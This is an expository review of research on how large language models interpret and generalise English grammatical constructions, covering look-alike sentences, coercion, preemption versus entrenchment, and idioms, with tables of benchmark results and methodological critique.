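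When Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi asked GPT-4 to group sentences from the same corpus, it scored 96 per cent on "the X-er, the Y-er" and 62 per cent on the resultative. In the inference test without examples, GPT-4o scored 70 per cent on "the X-er, the Y-er" and 94 per cent on the resultative. The models and tasks differ, but the reversal suggests that fixed words help a model recognise a construction more than they help it understand one. Bonial and colleagues suggest that constructions without fixed words are easier to understand because they are so common.

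### Ninety-nine look-alikes

The main test could overestimate a model's understanding, because a model that always gave a sentence pattern its usual meaning would do well on it. Scivetti and colleagues therefore collected sentences that have the same form as five of their constructions but a different meaning:

| Familiar construction | Look-alike | What the familiar meaning would wrongly imply |
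|---|---|---|
| "I brushed my hair smooth" | "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" | Burying brought the scholars to life |
| "Marco grabbed at the ladder railing" | "Other units exploded at this complex" | The units aimed their exploding at the complex |
| "We exported nickel to the United States" | "I introduced her to my boss" | The introduction moved her to where the boss was |
| "Armed troops marched to the substations" | "They're listening to the same podcast" | They travelled to the podcast by listening |
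| "Samsung flooded the market with advertising" | "I use a mouse with my left hand" | The mouse now contains a left hand |

They then wrote items about both the right meaning and the wrong one. The sentence about the emperor entails that the scholars were alive before he buried them, and contradicts "Burying caused the scholars to become alive". The resulting look-alike test has 99 items. The table compares it with the main test, with no examples in the prompt and with three constructional ones:

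| | Main test, no examples (%) | Main test, three examples (%) | Look-alikes, no examples (%) | Look-alikes, three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 79 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 96 | 58 | 57 |
| o1 | 90 | 90 | 46 | 45 |
| Second annotator's agreement | 90 | – | 83 | – |

GPT-4o's score fell 30 points and o1's fell 44, while agreement between the two human annotators fell 7. Examples in the prompt made almost no difference this time. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 52 per cent and the 8-billion version scored 38. Asking GPT-4o to explain its answer step by step lowered its score from 58 to 43 per cent.

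An earlier version of the study also used look-alikes as the prompt examples for the main test. A single look-alike lowered GPT-3.5's score from 60 to 38 per cent, but GPT-4o's stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 apparently copied the example's answer to sentences with the same shape.

### Why the scores fell

Scivetti and colleagues think the drop occurs because the resultative and the other familiar constructions are more entrenched than their look-alikes, so the models extend the familiar meaning to sentences where it doesn't belong. Some of GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. It labeled "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" a contradiction of "I bought the apples fresh", which would be right if the second sentence meant that buying the apples made them fresh.

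However, the researchers did not measure how common the constructions are, and the explanation is doubtful for some of them. "I use a mouse with my left hand" is an ordinary kind of English sentence, and people are unlikely to come across that kind less often than sentences about flooding a market with advertising.

The odd wording of the items could also have lowered the scores. The templates were written for the familiar constructions, so with look-alikes they produce second sentences such as "He caused the lamp to contain his head", about a man who hit a lamp with his head. In the earlier version of their paper, the researchers acknowledged that these phrasings are rarer and expected them to be harder for models.

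Some of the labels are also disputable. The item about the lamp is labeled a contradiction, but the annotation guidelines reserve that label for sentences that "must not be true". Hitting a lamp doesn't strictly rule out getting one's head stuck in it, so a careful reader could answer "neutral". The same goes for "He spoke to the workers on the street corner" and "He changed locations by speaking". A model that answered "neutral" to both would be marked wrong even if it hadn't confused any constructions. This might be one reason why step-by-step reasoning hurt GPT-4o and why o1 did worse than GPT-4o. The accuracy figures do not show how often the models gave the answer that fits the familiar construction, which is the error the entrenchment explanation predicts.

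The human score of 83 per cent only measures how often a second author agreed with the intended answers. Bonial and colleagues found that annotators initially agreed with only 71 to 80 per cent of their freely written items, and agreement reached 89 per cent only after they reworded the disputed ones. Nobody has given the look-alike items to ordinary English speakers, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

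With 99 items, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 58 per cent is about 10 points in either direction, so its score is still well below 83. The researchers also compared the hypothesis that scores were lower on the look-alikes with the hypothesis that they were the same on both tests. The data were 4.3 times as likely under the first hypothesis for the annotators, and about 360 million times as likely for GPT-4o. The drop is therefore real for these items, but the calculation doesn't identify its cause.

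The 99 items are too few for finer comparisons, however. Each construction has only about 20 items, and GPT-4o's score with three examples ranged from 46 to 57 per cent depending only on the wording of the prompt.

Scivetti and colleagues also warn that training models on more web text may reinforce the error, and that the models' architecture may be the cause. But in their own results, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, which is partly evidence against this.

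The scores are for models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published results on the 99 items for models from 2026, although a 2026 paper by Bonial and colleagues cites the drop and tests GPT-5.4 on other tasks. Oba and Sugawara found that GPT-5 interpreted most constructions accurately, but their test has no look-alikes to compare the resultatives with. The 2025 results are good evidence that strong models once did much worse on these items than on ordinary ones, but they can't show whether current models still do.

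### "So happy that I cried"

An earlier test used look-alikes without any templates. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, studied sentences with "so", an adjective and a "that" clause. In "It was so heavy that it fell", the weight caused the fall. Linguists call this the causal excess construction, because having too much of some quality leads to a result. Other sentences of the same shape have different meanings, and removing "so" brings out the difference:

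| Sentence | What caused what | The sentence without "so" |
|---|---|---|
| "It was so big that it fell over" | Its size caused the fall | Not grammatical |
| "I was so happy that I cried" | Happiness caused the crying | Changes meaning: the speaker is now happy about having cried |
| "I was so happy that I was freed" | Being freed caused the happiness | Keeps its basic meaning |
| "I was so certain that I saw you" | Neither caused the other | Keeps its basic meaning |

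The researchers collected 323 such sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. These include 111 pairs that share an adjective but differ in construction, so a model can't rely on the adjective alone. For each inference item, the model had to judge whether the version without "so" follows from the original. It follows for "I was so happy that I was freed" but not for "I was so happy that I cried".

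GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 got about 90 per cent right when the second sentence followed from the first, and less than 10 per cent when it did not. A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100 and 0, so the 90 per cent is not evidence of understanding. Earlier researchers found the same bias in BERT, which tended to accept any second sentence made from the words of the first. Oba and Sugawara mention this kind of shortcut as a reason to prefer minimal pairs to inference items.

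Zhou and colleagues then asked GPT-4 directly whether the feeling caused the event in the other clause. It was right 84 per cent of the time for sentences like "I was so happy that I cried", but only 9 per cent for sentences like "I was so happy that I was freed", because it usually said yes to both. When it had to choose between the two directions, it scored 55 and 79 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It also usually claimed a causal link in sentences like "I was so certain that I saw you".

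Llama 2 did somewhat better when asked whether the feeling was the cause, scoring 94 and 47 per cent. Probes trained on models' internal representations also distinguished the constructions better than a simple word-counting program, even for adjectives not in the probes' training data. Some of the information was therefore available to the models when they gave wrong answers.

The models have difficulty with the meaning of such sentences, yet Rozner and colleagues could sort nearly all of them by the probability that RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, gave the word "so". Zhou and colleagues tested form by asking for judgments instead, and GPT-4 labelled sentences like "It was big that it fell over" ungrammatical only 36 per cent of the time. Part of the contrast therefore comes from asking models questions instead of measuring their probabilities.

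The inference items could also mislead people. Someone reading quickly might accept that "I was happy that I cried" follows from "I was so happy that I cried", because both sentences mention happiness and crying. Zhou and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would make this mistake. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current ones.

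### Training on constructional inference

Models might fail on look-alikes only because they have had little practice with items about constructions. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) investigated this in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* by fine-tuning models (training them further on a particular task). They generated 32,000 items for the eight constructions in Scivetti and colleagues' main test, with first sentences such as "The chef chopped the carrots thin". They left some verbs out of the training items to check that the models were learning more than individual verbs.

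One of the researchers checked 100 items and agreed with the label on 94, but many of the items were too easy. The entailed sentence was sometimes almost a copy of the first, and the contradicted one was often just the first with a word replaced by its opposite. Filling templates automatically also produced nonsense, such as a sentence about how hard it was to get a robot to succeed, "let alone the knapsack".

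The researchers fine-tuned two small models and, because of the cost, gave GPT-4o three examples in the prompt instead:

| Model | Main test, before (%) | Main test, after (%) | Look-alikes, before (%) | Look-alikes, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B, fine-tuned | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 88 | 91 | 64 | 65 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped the small models with the familiar constructions but hardly at all with the look-alikes. Llama gained 6 points, or about six items, from a starting score at the level of guessing. GPT-4o's starting score on the look-alikes was 64 per cent, compared with 58 in the original study, so the result can change by 6 points from one run of the test to another.

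Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and don't learn the meaning of constructions in a way that transfers. The training items are weak evidence for that conclusion because they covered only the familiar constructions. Every resultative among them fit the pattern that an adjective after the object names a result, and none showed when that pattern fails. If anything, this training should have made the models more likely to say that buying the apples made them fresh.

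A fairer experiment would add a few kinds of look-alike to the training and test on the others. A model could learn from "I bought the apples fresh" that a pattern's meaning depends partly on the verb and the object. The test would be whether it then understood "I use a mouse with my left hand".

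## Testing new combinations of words and constructions

Speakers also have to judge combinations they have never encountered. English speakers order "a water" in a restaurant, and the waiter understands them, although "water" doesn't normally take "a". Most avoid "explain me this", although its meaning is just as clear as that of "tell me this", which is fine. Linguists call this pattern, in which speakers extend a construction to some new words but not others, partial productivity.

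It is hard to explain how people learn which new combinations of words and constructions are acceptable. They can't simply avoid whatever they have never heard. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, compare two passive sentences, "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" and "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Hardly anyone has heard either verb in the passive, but English speakers accept the first sentence and reject the second. Parents don't help much, since they mostly respond to what a child means, not how the child says it. This problem is called Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979.

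### Coercion, preemption and entrenchment

Listeners understand "a water" through coercion, in which a word whose meaning doesn't fit the construction around it takes on a meaning that does. The linguist Laura Michaelis stated this idea in 2004 as the override principle. "A" goes with countable things, so a listener takes "a water" to mean a glass or bottle of it. Similarly, drinking requires a liquid, so "the bottle" in "I drank the bottle" means its contents.

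A listener can work these meanings out because the construction shows what kind of meaning is missing. Bonial and colleagues point out that nothing comparable leads a speaker to avoid "the asleep cat". Adjectives like "asleep" and "aloft" come from prepositional phrases, which is why they don't go before nouns. Few speakers know that history, so they have to learn the restriction some other way.

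One proposal is statistical preemption, which Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, describe as repeatedly hearing one wording where one might have expected another, and concluding that the expected wording is wrong. Children who keep hearing "went" where they would have said "goed" eventually drop "goed". Sentence patterns are harder to learn this way, because two patterns almost never have exactly the same use. "She told someone the story" and "She told the story to someone" are both good English, so hearing one can't rule out the other. To rule out the two-object version with another verb, a learner has to notice that people always use the version with "to" on occasions when the two-object version would have suited at least as well. One occasion proves little, since the speaker may have had a special reason or made a slip.

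The rival proposal is entrenchment. Here every use of a verb counts against the uses the learner hasn't heard, whether or not the two are alternatives. In its favour, children accept "The magician vanished the rabbit" more readily than the same sentence with "disappeared", and "disappear" is the more common verb. Anatol Stefanowitsch gave the idea a numerical form. In his corpus of 136,551 verbs, "say" occurs 3,333 times and the two-object pattern 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined at random, "say" would turn up in the two-object pattern about

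1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 ≈ 44.5 times.

It never does, and a learner who kept such counts could infer that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong.

Boyd and Goldberg object that this would also rule out good sentences. "Pray", "cough" and "snore" are common verbs that almost never take an object, but people write that someone "prayed her way through" a difficulty or was "snoring his head off". Preemption allows these because "she prayed" doesn't mean the same thing and so was never an alternative. A supporter of entrenchment could reply that it only makes new uses less likely, without forbidding them.

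Preemption and entrenchment are very hard to separate in people. Every "made him laugh" that could preempt "laughed him" is also a use of "laugh", so it counts as evidence under both proposals, and nobody can record everything a child has heard. The best human evidence comes from invented words. In a 1999 experiment by Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello, some six- and seven-year-olds heard only "The cow is chamming", while others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". The second group was less than half as likely to say that Ernie "chammed the cow". *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises five artificial-language experiments that Anna Samara and colleagues published in 2025. All five supported preemption, and three found no effect of entrenchment. Earlier studies of English verbs gave less clear results, and one from 2015 found an effect of entrenchment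 but not of preemption.

### "The asleep cat"

Boyd and Goldberg ran three experiments in which people produced sentences with given adjectives. The first produced the 58-point gap between adjectives like "asleep" and adjectives like "sleeping". With invented adjectives, people put those that resembled "asleep" before the noun 62 per cent of the time and the others 88 per cent. The gap was smaller, at 26 points, but still there, so people had cautiously extended the restriction to words they had never heard.

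In the second experiment, people first met some of the invented adjectives after the noun, in relative clauses. One or two such examples made people more likely to avoid putting those adjectives before the noun, and the effect extended to other invented adjectives of the same type. In the third experiment, people ignored examples in which something else explained the word order. An example would be "the cat, asleep and proud of itself", because "proud of itself" can't go before a noun anyway. This is the most impressive of the three results, because a learner who only counted word orders would have treated those examples like any others.

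Yang (2015) disputes the preemption account, arguing that children can learn the restriction from positive evidence (the sentences they do hear) without comparing them with alternatives. A reply, *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, defends the preemption account. The dispute also affects tests of language models, because avoiding "the asleep cat" shows that a model has learned the restriction but not how it did so.

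### Sipping the glempkit

Bonial and colleagues tested coercion and avoidance on the same seven models. They first tested coercion with familiar words, in pairs such as "Mary drained the bottle" and "Mary broke the wine". Linguists expect people to prefer the first, because a word for a container can readily refer to its contents, while the reverse is rare. They then used invented nouns such as "glempkit", each introduced in four sentences. The table shows how often each model chose the sentence in which the word for a container referred to its contents.

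| | Scored by | Familiar words (%) | Invented words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | choice | 90 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | choice | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | choice | 66 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | surprisal | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | choice | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | surprisal | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | choice | 74 | 53 |
| Two people | choice | – | 94 |

Every model did better than chance on familiar words. With 60 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 37 and 63 per cent, so only GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B are clearly above chance on invented words. Bonial and colleagues conclude that larger models coerce in a humanlike way, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers scored one by its choices and the other by surprisal.

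The pairs also differ in more than the type of coercion. One ends with somebody sipping the "glempkit" and the other with somebody chipping the "tropmir", a substance. A model might prefer the first because people write about sipping things more often than about chipping them. Testing the last sentences without the four that introduce the invented word would have shown how much of the preference came from those sentences alone, but the study reports no such baseline. The models also weren't asked what "glempkit" meant in the final sentence. Their choices fit the override principle but are indirect evidence that a model reinterpreted the word.

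### Avoiding "the asneld cat"

For the second experiment, Bonial and colleagues extended Boyd and Goldberg's materials to 40 items. They paired each adjective like "asleep" with a near-synonym that goes freely before nouns, such as "sleeping". This addresses the objection that "the asleep cat" is odd only because a temporary state is a poor way to identify a cat, since "the sleeping cat" refers to the same state. Models chose between "The asleep cat purred" and "The cat that was asleep purred", and between the matching sentences with "sleeping". In the version with invented words, "asneld" replaced "asleep" and "blelming" replaced "sleeping".

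The figures show how often each model, or Boyd and Goldberg's participants, put the adjective before the noun:

| | "Asleep" type (%) | "Sleeping" type (%) | "Asneld" type (%) | "Blelming" type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |
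| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 45 | 72.5 | 35 | 42.5 |

With real words, all five models avoided the "asleep" type, GPT-5.4 more strongly than people did. With invented words, the difference between the two types shrank to a few points or reversed. But when Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash to classify the invented adjectives as restricted or ordinary, each was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can identify the restricted class but don't apply its restriction to new members.

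This is the most interesting result in the study, and I trust it more for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash than for the other models. Each percentage is based on 40 choices, so the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of around 20 points. That is small enough to show that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash lack the 26-point gap that people showed. The other three models have gaps of 5 to 7.5 points in the same direction as people, and a gap close to the human one is within the margin of error or just outside it.

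The comparison with people is also loose. Boyd and Goldberg's participants made up sentences, while the models picked one of two. The participants responded to 20 items and the models to 40, and the participants did not see the invented words that the models saw. Bonial and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems, so they compare the direction and size of the gaps instead of the percentages.

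The results for the two models scored by surprisal are even harder to interpret. With real words, these models' preference appeared in the sizes of the penalties but not in counts of which version had the lower surprisal. For invented words, the study reports only the counts. By this measure, Qwen3-32B put the "asneld" type before the noun 75 per cent of the time and the "blelming" type 30 per cent of the time, the opposite of what people do. Spelling may be part of the reason. "Blelming" ends like a verb form, so "the cat that was blelming" resembles "the cat that was sleeping" and should have a low surprisal whatever the model has learned about adjectives.

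The classification result also has a simpler explanation. Asking whether a word is restricted draws attention to its form, and "asneld" begins with "a" while "blelming" doesn't. A model could answer correctly from the first letter without treating "asneld" like "asleep" in ordinary sentences. The first letter is an unreliable cue, though, since many adjectives that begin with "a", such as "absurd" and "active", can go before nouns.

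### Blesping and brulming

The last experiment used the two-object pattern. Verbs of giving, such as "sell" and "hand", occur both in this pattern and with "to". Verbs of moving something, such as "push" and "carry", mostly occur only with "to", so people say "Push the box to me" and not "Push me the box". Bonial and colleagues introduced each invented verb in four sentences. A baker "blesped" a loaf in exchange for coins, and a conveyor belt "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse. The model then chose between "Sarah blesped her sister the document" and "Sarah blesped the document to her sister". If it used the verb's meaning, it should accept the two-object version about half the time for "blesp" and almost never for "brulm".

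| Two-object version chosen (%) | Giving, real verbs | Moving, real verbs | Giving, invented verbs | Moving, invented verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 10 | 35 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 37.5 | 27.5 | 35 | 32.5 |

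Most models lose the distinction when the verbs are new. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o mini keep more than half of it, although the study's title, *Models Coerce, but do not Preempt*, somewhat obscures this. Bonial and colleagues suggest that this restriction is easier to extend to new verbs because it depends on meaning, which is also why they don't count it as true preemption. DeepSeek V4-Flash's row looks like a failure of the method. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50 per cent in every column.

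No people judged these sentences; the expected figures come from earlier research on corpora and children. The sentences also favour "to" for reasons unrelated to the verb. Bresnan's telephone data showed that English speakers prefer the two-object version when the recipient is short and already familiar. Bonial and colleagues say they found similar results when they repeated the experiment with pronouns as recipients, but they haven't published the details.

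They attribute the difference between coercion and avoidance to what training text contains. The clash in "drank the bottle" appears in the text, but the combinations writers avoid do not, so a model trained to predict the next word gets no direct signal from them. I think this is only partly right. A model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, so each time "explained" precedes "the" in training, the probability of "me" in that position goes down. This is a kind of negative evidence, and it would account for the models' good results with real words. It can't help with "asneld", which the model has never seen before the test.

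### Removing "made him laugh"

Preemption and entrenchment both predict that a learner will avoid "the asleep cat". Determining which one is responsible requires control over the learner's input, which controlled rearing provides. The same method showed how models learn "a beautiful five days". In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained small models on about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They studied six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", where adults say "Mom made the baby laugh".

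For each verb they made two versions of the training text:

- In the first, they deleted every sentence like "She made him laugh", which is the evidence that should preempt "She laughed him".
- In the second, they kept those sentences and deleted the same number of other uses of the verb, such as "He is laughing".

"Laugh" is equally frequent in both versions of the training data, so entrenchment predicts no difference. Preemption predicts that models trained without "made him laugh" will assign lower surprisal to "Tommy laughed Mary", because their training data lacks the phrasing that would preempt it. Wang and colleagues measured the average surprisal per word of 100 such sentences for each verb, with five training runs per version.

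The researchers first confirmed that models trained on the full text preferred "Tommy made Mary laugh" to "Tommy laughed Mary" and had the opposite preference for verbs like "hit". But when they deleted the preempting sentences for a single verb, the results mostly contradicted what preemption predicts. Models that had never seen "made him laugh" gave "Tommy laughed Mary" a slightly lower probability than models that had seen it.

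Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat the two patterns as related. Verbs like "boil" occur in both, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so a model may learn that a verb found in one pattern can probably appear in the other. To check this, they measured surprisal during training, before and after each batch of text that contained a "made him laugh" sentence. "Tommy made Mary laugh" and "Tommy laughed Mary" tended to become more or less surprising together. If preemption were at work, one should have become more surprising as the other became less surprising.

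Deleting these sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, had a weak effect in the direction of preemption. This could be because the models no longer had the examples that linked the two patterns. But when the researchers deleted the sentences only for verbs that take no object, leaving the examples with verbs like "boil" in place, the effect was about as strong for most of the six verbs. That looks more like preemption, learned from a whole class of verbs instead of one verb at a time. Linguists have usually treated preemption as specific to each verb, and Wang and colleagues propose testing the broader version on people.

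I find the comparison between the two texts very convincing as a design, but the results for single verbs rest on few sentences. The text contains 99 sentences like "made him laugh" among 1,781 uses of "laugh", and only 15 such sentences for "smile". When the researchers repeated the experiment without reducing every verb to its dictionary form, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" reversed. They also counted sentences with "let", "get" and "have" along with "make". "Let him go" gives permission, so I would not expect it to compete with "go him". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sentences they treat as preempting may not be real alternatives. Removing those would make any preemption effect easier to detect.

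Bonial and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' study as consistent with theirs, but the results don't clearly agree. Bonial and colleagues found that models avoid odd combinations for individual familiar words but don't extend this to new words of the same class. Wang and colleagues found no preemption from a verb's own sentences and a little from its class. These findings are compatible only if models avoid "the asleep cat" for some reason other than preemption, perhaps entrenchment, and Bonial and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish preemption from entrenchment.

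### When the measure contains the answer

Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026. For each verb, they subtracted the surprisal of the usual sentence, such as "donated the books to the library", from that of its odd alternative, such as "donated the library the books". In Llama 2 7B, the differences for 80 verbs correlated at 0.79 with people's judgments.

To compare the two explanations, they gave each verb a preemption score, which estimates the share of its uses that have the conventional form:

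(conventional uses + 1) / (conventional uses + unconventional uses + 2)

On Guo and colleagues' preemption score, a verb with 98 uses in the pattern with "to" and none in the two-object pattern scores 0.99 (99/100), and a verb with 49 uses in each scores 0.5. Their entrenchment score is the logarithm of the verb's total frequency in the two patterns. The preemption score predicted the surprisal differences well after controlling for entrenchment (a partial correlation of 0.72), while the entrenchment score added little (0.24). They also trained GPT-2 further on new sentences with ten verbs. Tripling the conventional form raised the surprisal difference by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling the unconventional form lowered it by only 0.29. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that conventional forms were already more common in the original training text.

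Wang and colleagues think this gives a false picture, because the measure includes the same sentence that is supposed to do the preempting. The illustrative numbers below show the problem:

| Training text | "Tommy laughed Mary" | "Tommy made Mary laugh" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "made him laugh" sentences | 8.8 bits | 5.0 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Without them | 9.0 bits | 5.6 bits | 3.4 bits |

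"Tommy laughed Mary" has lower surprisal in the model trained with the "made him laugh" sentences, which is the opposite of what preemption predicts. The difference in surprisal between the odd sentence and the good one is still larger in that model, but only because it has had more training on the good sentence. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. When they measured this difference instead of the odd sentence's surprisal alone, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, even though the odd sentence's surprisal had fallen.

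The criticism is right about the training experiment, because tripling the sentences with "donated the books to the library" will make that wording more probable whether or not the probability of the alternative changes. The difference is still useful, since predicting which wording a speaker will choose requires both surprisals. But the learning puzzle is how a learner comes to reject "laughed Mary", so the odd sentence has to be measured by itself. Raw surprisal also depends on a sentence's length and words, but these stay the same when the same sentence is compared across two models.

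In their one argument that doesn't involve a model, Guo and colleagues report that their preemption score predicts people's choices between the two dative patterns (0.58) and their entrenchment score doesn't (0.12). I doubt we can learn much about entrenchment from this. People were choosing between two wordings, so I'd expect the preemption score to predict their choices, because it is based on the share of uses in one wording. The entrenchment score is based on total frequency, which was unlikely to predict them, since "give" is extremely common and people use it in both patterns.

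### What one sentence can teach about a new verb

Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, found something closer to preemption with a different method. They trained models with 8.4 million parameters on 4.2 million words of speech to children, then taught each model an invented verb, "pilked", from a single example, updating only the model's representation of that word. Then they measured the probability of "pilked" in the pattern it had not appeared in.

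The wording of the example affected the models' results. "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" follows the usual preference for putting short, familiar things first, so its order needs no further explanation. "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me" goes against this preference, and a speaker who could have said "pilked me a ball with stars" probably would have. A learner who reasons this way should be more doubtful about the two-object version after the second example. As this reasoning predicts, the models gave "pilked" a higher probability in the pattern the example hadn't used when the example matched the usual order more closely.

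Misra and Kim compared 128 ways of scoring the examples, and the score based on the usual order fitted the models' behaviour best. The first thing mentioned after the verb had more influence than the second. Their models also behaved like the children in three earlier experiments. For example, they generalised more readily from the two-object pattern to the pattern with "to" than in the other direction.

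The main result may have a less interesting explanation. A model may learn a new verb better from a natural sentence and so give it a higher probability in every pattern. Checking whether "pilked" also became more probable in the pattern it *had* appeared in would distinguish the two explanations. Misra and Kim present the result as a hypothesis to test on children.

Bonial and colleagues describe this result as complementary to their own. Misra and Kim's models saw "pilked" in one of the two patterns, so they had some evidence to reason from, while "blesp" and "brulm" appeared in neither pattern before the test. Models can also learn preferences without seeing either pattern. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained without any sentences like "give him the book" still preferred to put the shorter phrase first.

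Leong and Linzen trained models on 100 million words of web text and measured the "passive drop", or how much worse a sentence gets when it is made passive. Across verbs, the models' passive drops had a correlation of 0.9 with those of English speakers. In one experiment, they removed all but 18 of the 1,146 passive sentences with the verb "drop" from the training data, so that it occurred in the passive as rarely as "last" does. The altered verb's passive drop rose in all twelve pairs of verbs they tried, but usually not to the level of verbs like "last", so the models don't rely on frequency alone.

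In another experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text, only in active sentences and up to 2,000 times. The more often the models saw the verb, the larger its passive drop became, which they count as support for entrenchment. But the passive drop is also a difference between scores, so Wang and colleagues' objection applies to it. As the models saw the verb more often, its test sentences scored higher in both the active and the passive. The drop grew only because the active scores rose faster, so it is weak evidence that the models were learning to reject the passive.

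Leong and Linzen also expected verbs to be easier to passivise when the action changes something, as "rob" does and "border" does not. In that experiment, however, the invented verb had a *larger* passive drop in sentences of the "rob" kind, so it was harder to passivise, although they describe the opposite in their general discussion. The effect was small and barely significant, and I wouldn't rely on it in either direction.

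### An experiment that could settle it

The cleanest test would combine the design of Wang and colleagues with the verb from Brooks and Tomasello's experiment. A researcher would add "cham" to a model's training text in two versions. One would have 200 sentences like "The cow is chamming". The other would have 100 of those and 100 like "Ernie made the cow cham", all in situations where "Ernie chammed the cow" would have served just as well. The totals have to match, because a model finds any verb less surprising the more it sees of it. The measure would be the surprisal of "Ernie chammed the cow" alone:

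| If the models learn by | "Ernie chammed the cow" after the mixed version |
|---|---|
| Preemption | more surprising |
| Entrenchment | equally surprising |
| Treating the two patterns as related | less surprising |

Varying the number of sentences from a handful to several thousand would show whether the single-verb results in the study of "laugh" came from having too few examples. Testing larger models would show whether they came from the model's size (115 million parameters). The adjectives need a similar test. A model whose training data included "the cat that was asneld" a few dozen times would be in roughly the same position as the people in Boyd and Goldberg's second experiment.

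People would have to take the same tests as the models. Samara's artificial languages show that adults and children can learn from controlled input of this kind. It would cost little to give Bonial and colleagues' 40 invented adjective items to a few hundred English speakers, with the same two options the models had. If people chose "the asneld cat" as often as GPT-5.4 did, the apparent difference between models and people would be a difference between choosing a sentence and producing one.

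## Testing idioms and meaning that depends on context

Someone who knows only the words "kick" and "bucket" could not work out that "kick the bucket" means "die". Idioms like this belong to the large appendix to the grammar that Fillmore and colleagues described. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) cites an estimate of 25,000 fixed expressions in English, the same order of magnitude as the number of single words.

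Many idioms are also partly open. "Throw someone a bone" has a slot for the person who gets the small favour. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a computer model of constructions that can extend "not the sharpest tool in the box" to "not the crunchiest chip in the bag". Both follow the pattern "not the X-est Y in the Z", and a listener who has never heard the second can still tell that it is an insult.

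Ordinary-looking adjective-noun pairs can also have meanings of their own. Besides green tea and green cards, Weissweiler and colleagues mention that Cambridge blue is a shade of green and that a red book may be about communism. A red line can be a limit that nobody may cross without consequences or a line in red ink, and a reader has to choose between the two meanings from the context.

Researchers test this kind of knowledge in four main ways:

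| Task | Item | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an idiom is literal | "She had caved in, but it still went against the grain" | Idiomatic |
| Paraphrasing an idiom | "This problem is before breakfast" (a Japanese idiom, translated word for word) | "This problem is very easy" |
| Explaining a new phrase | "Chocolate crocodile" | A piece of chocolate in the shape of a crocodile |
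| Finding what a sentence takes for granted | "Nadia has stopped taking the bus" | Nadia used to take the bus |

### Sanding against the grain

MAGPIE, a 2020 dataset, contains more than 56,000 English examples of possible idioms in context. A model has to decide whether each use is idiomatic or literal. SemEval-2022 Task 2, a competition between research teams, set the same task for short expressions such as "big fish" in English, Portuguese and Galician.

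A model can do well on MAGPIE without much attention to context. In the test set that *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) uses, 70 per cent of the examples are idiomatic, so a model that always chose the idiomatic meaning would be right 70 per cent of the time. The literal examples also tend to change the idiom's wording. "He kicked the bucket" could mean that he died, but "The bucket was kicked by him" is almost certainly about a bucket. A model could learn to label unusual wording as literal and ignore the rest of the sentence.

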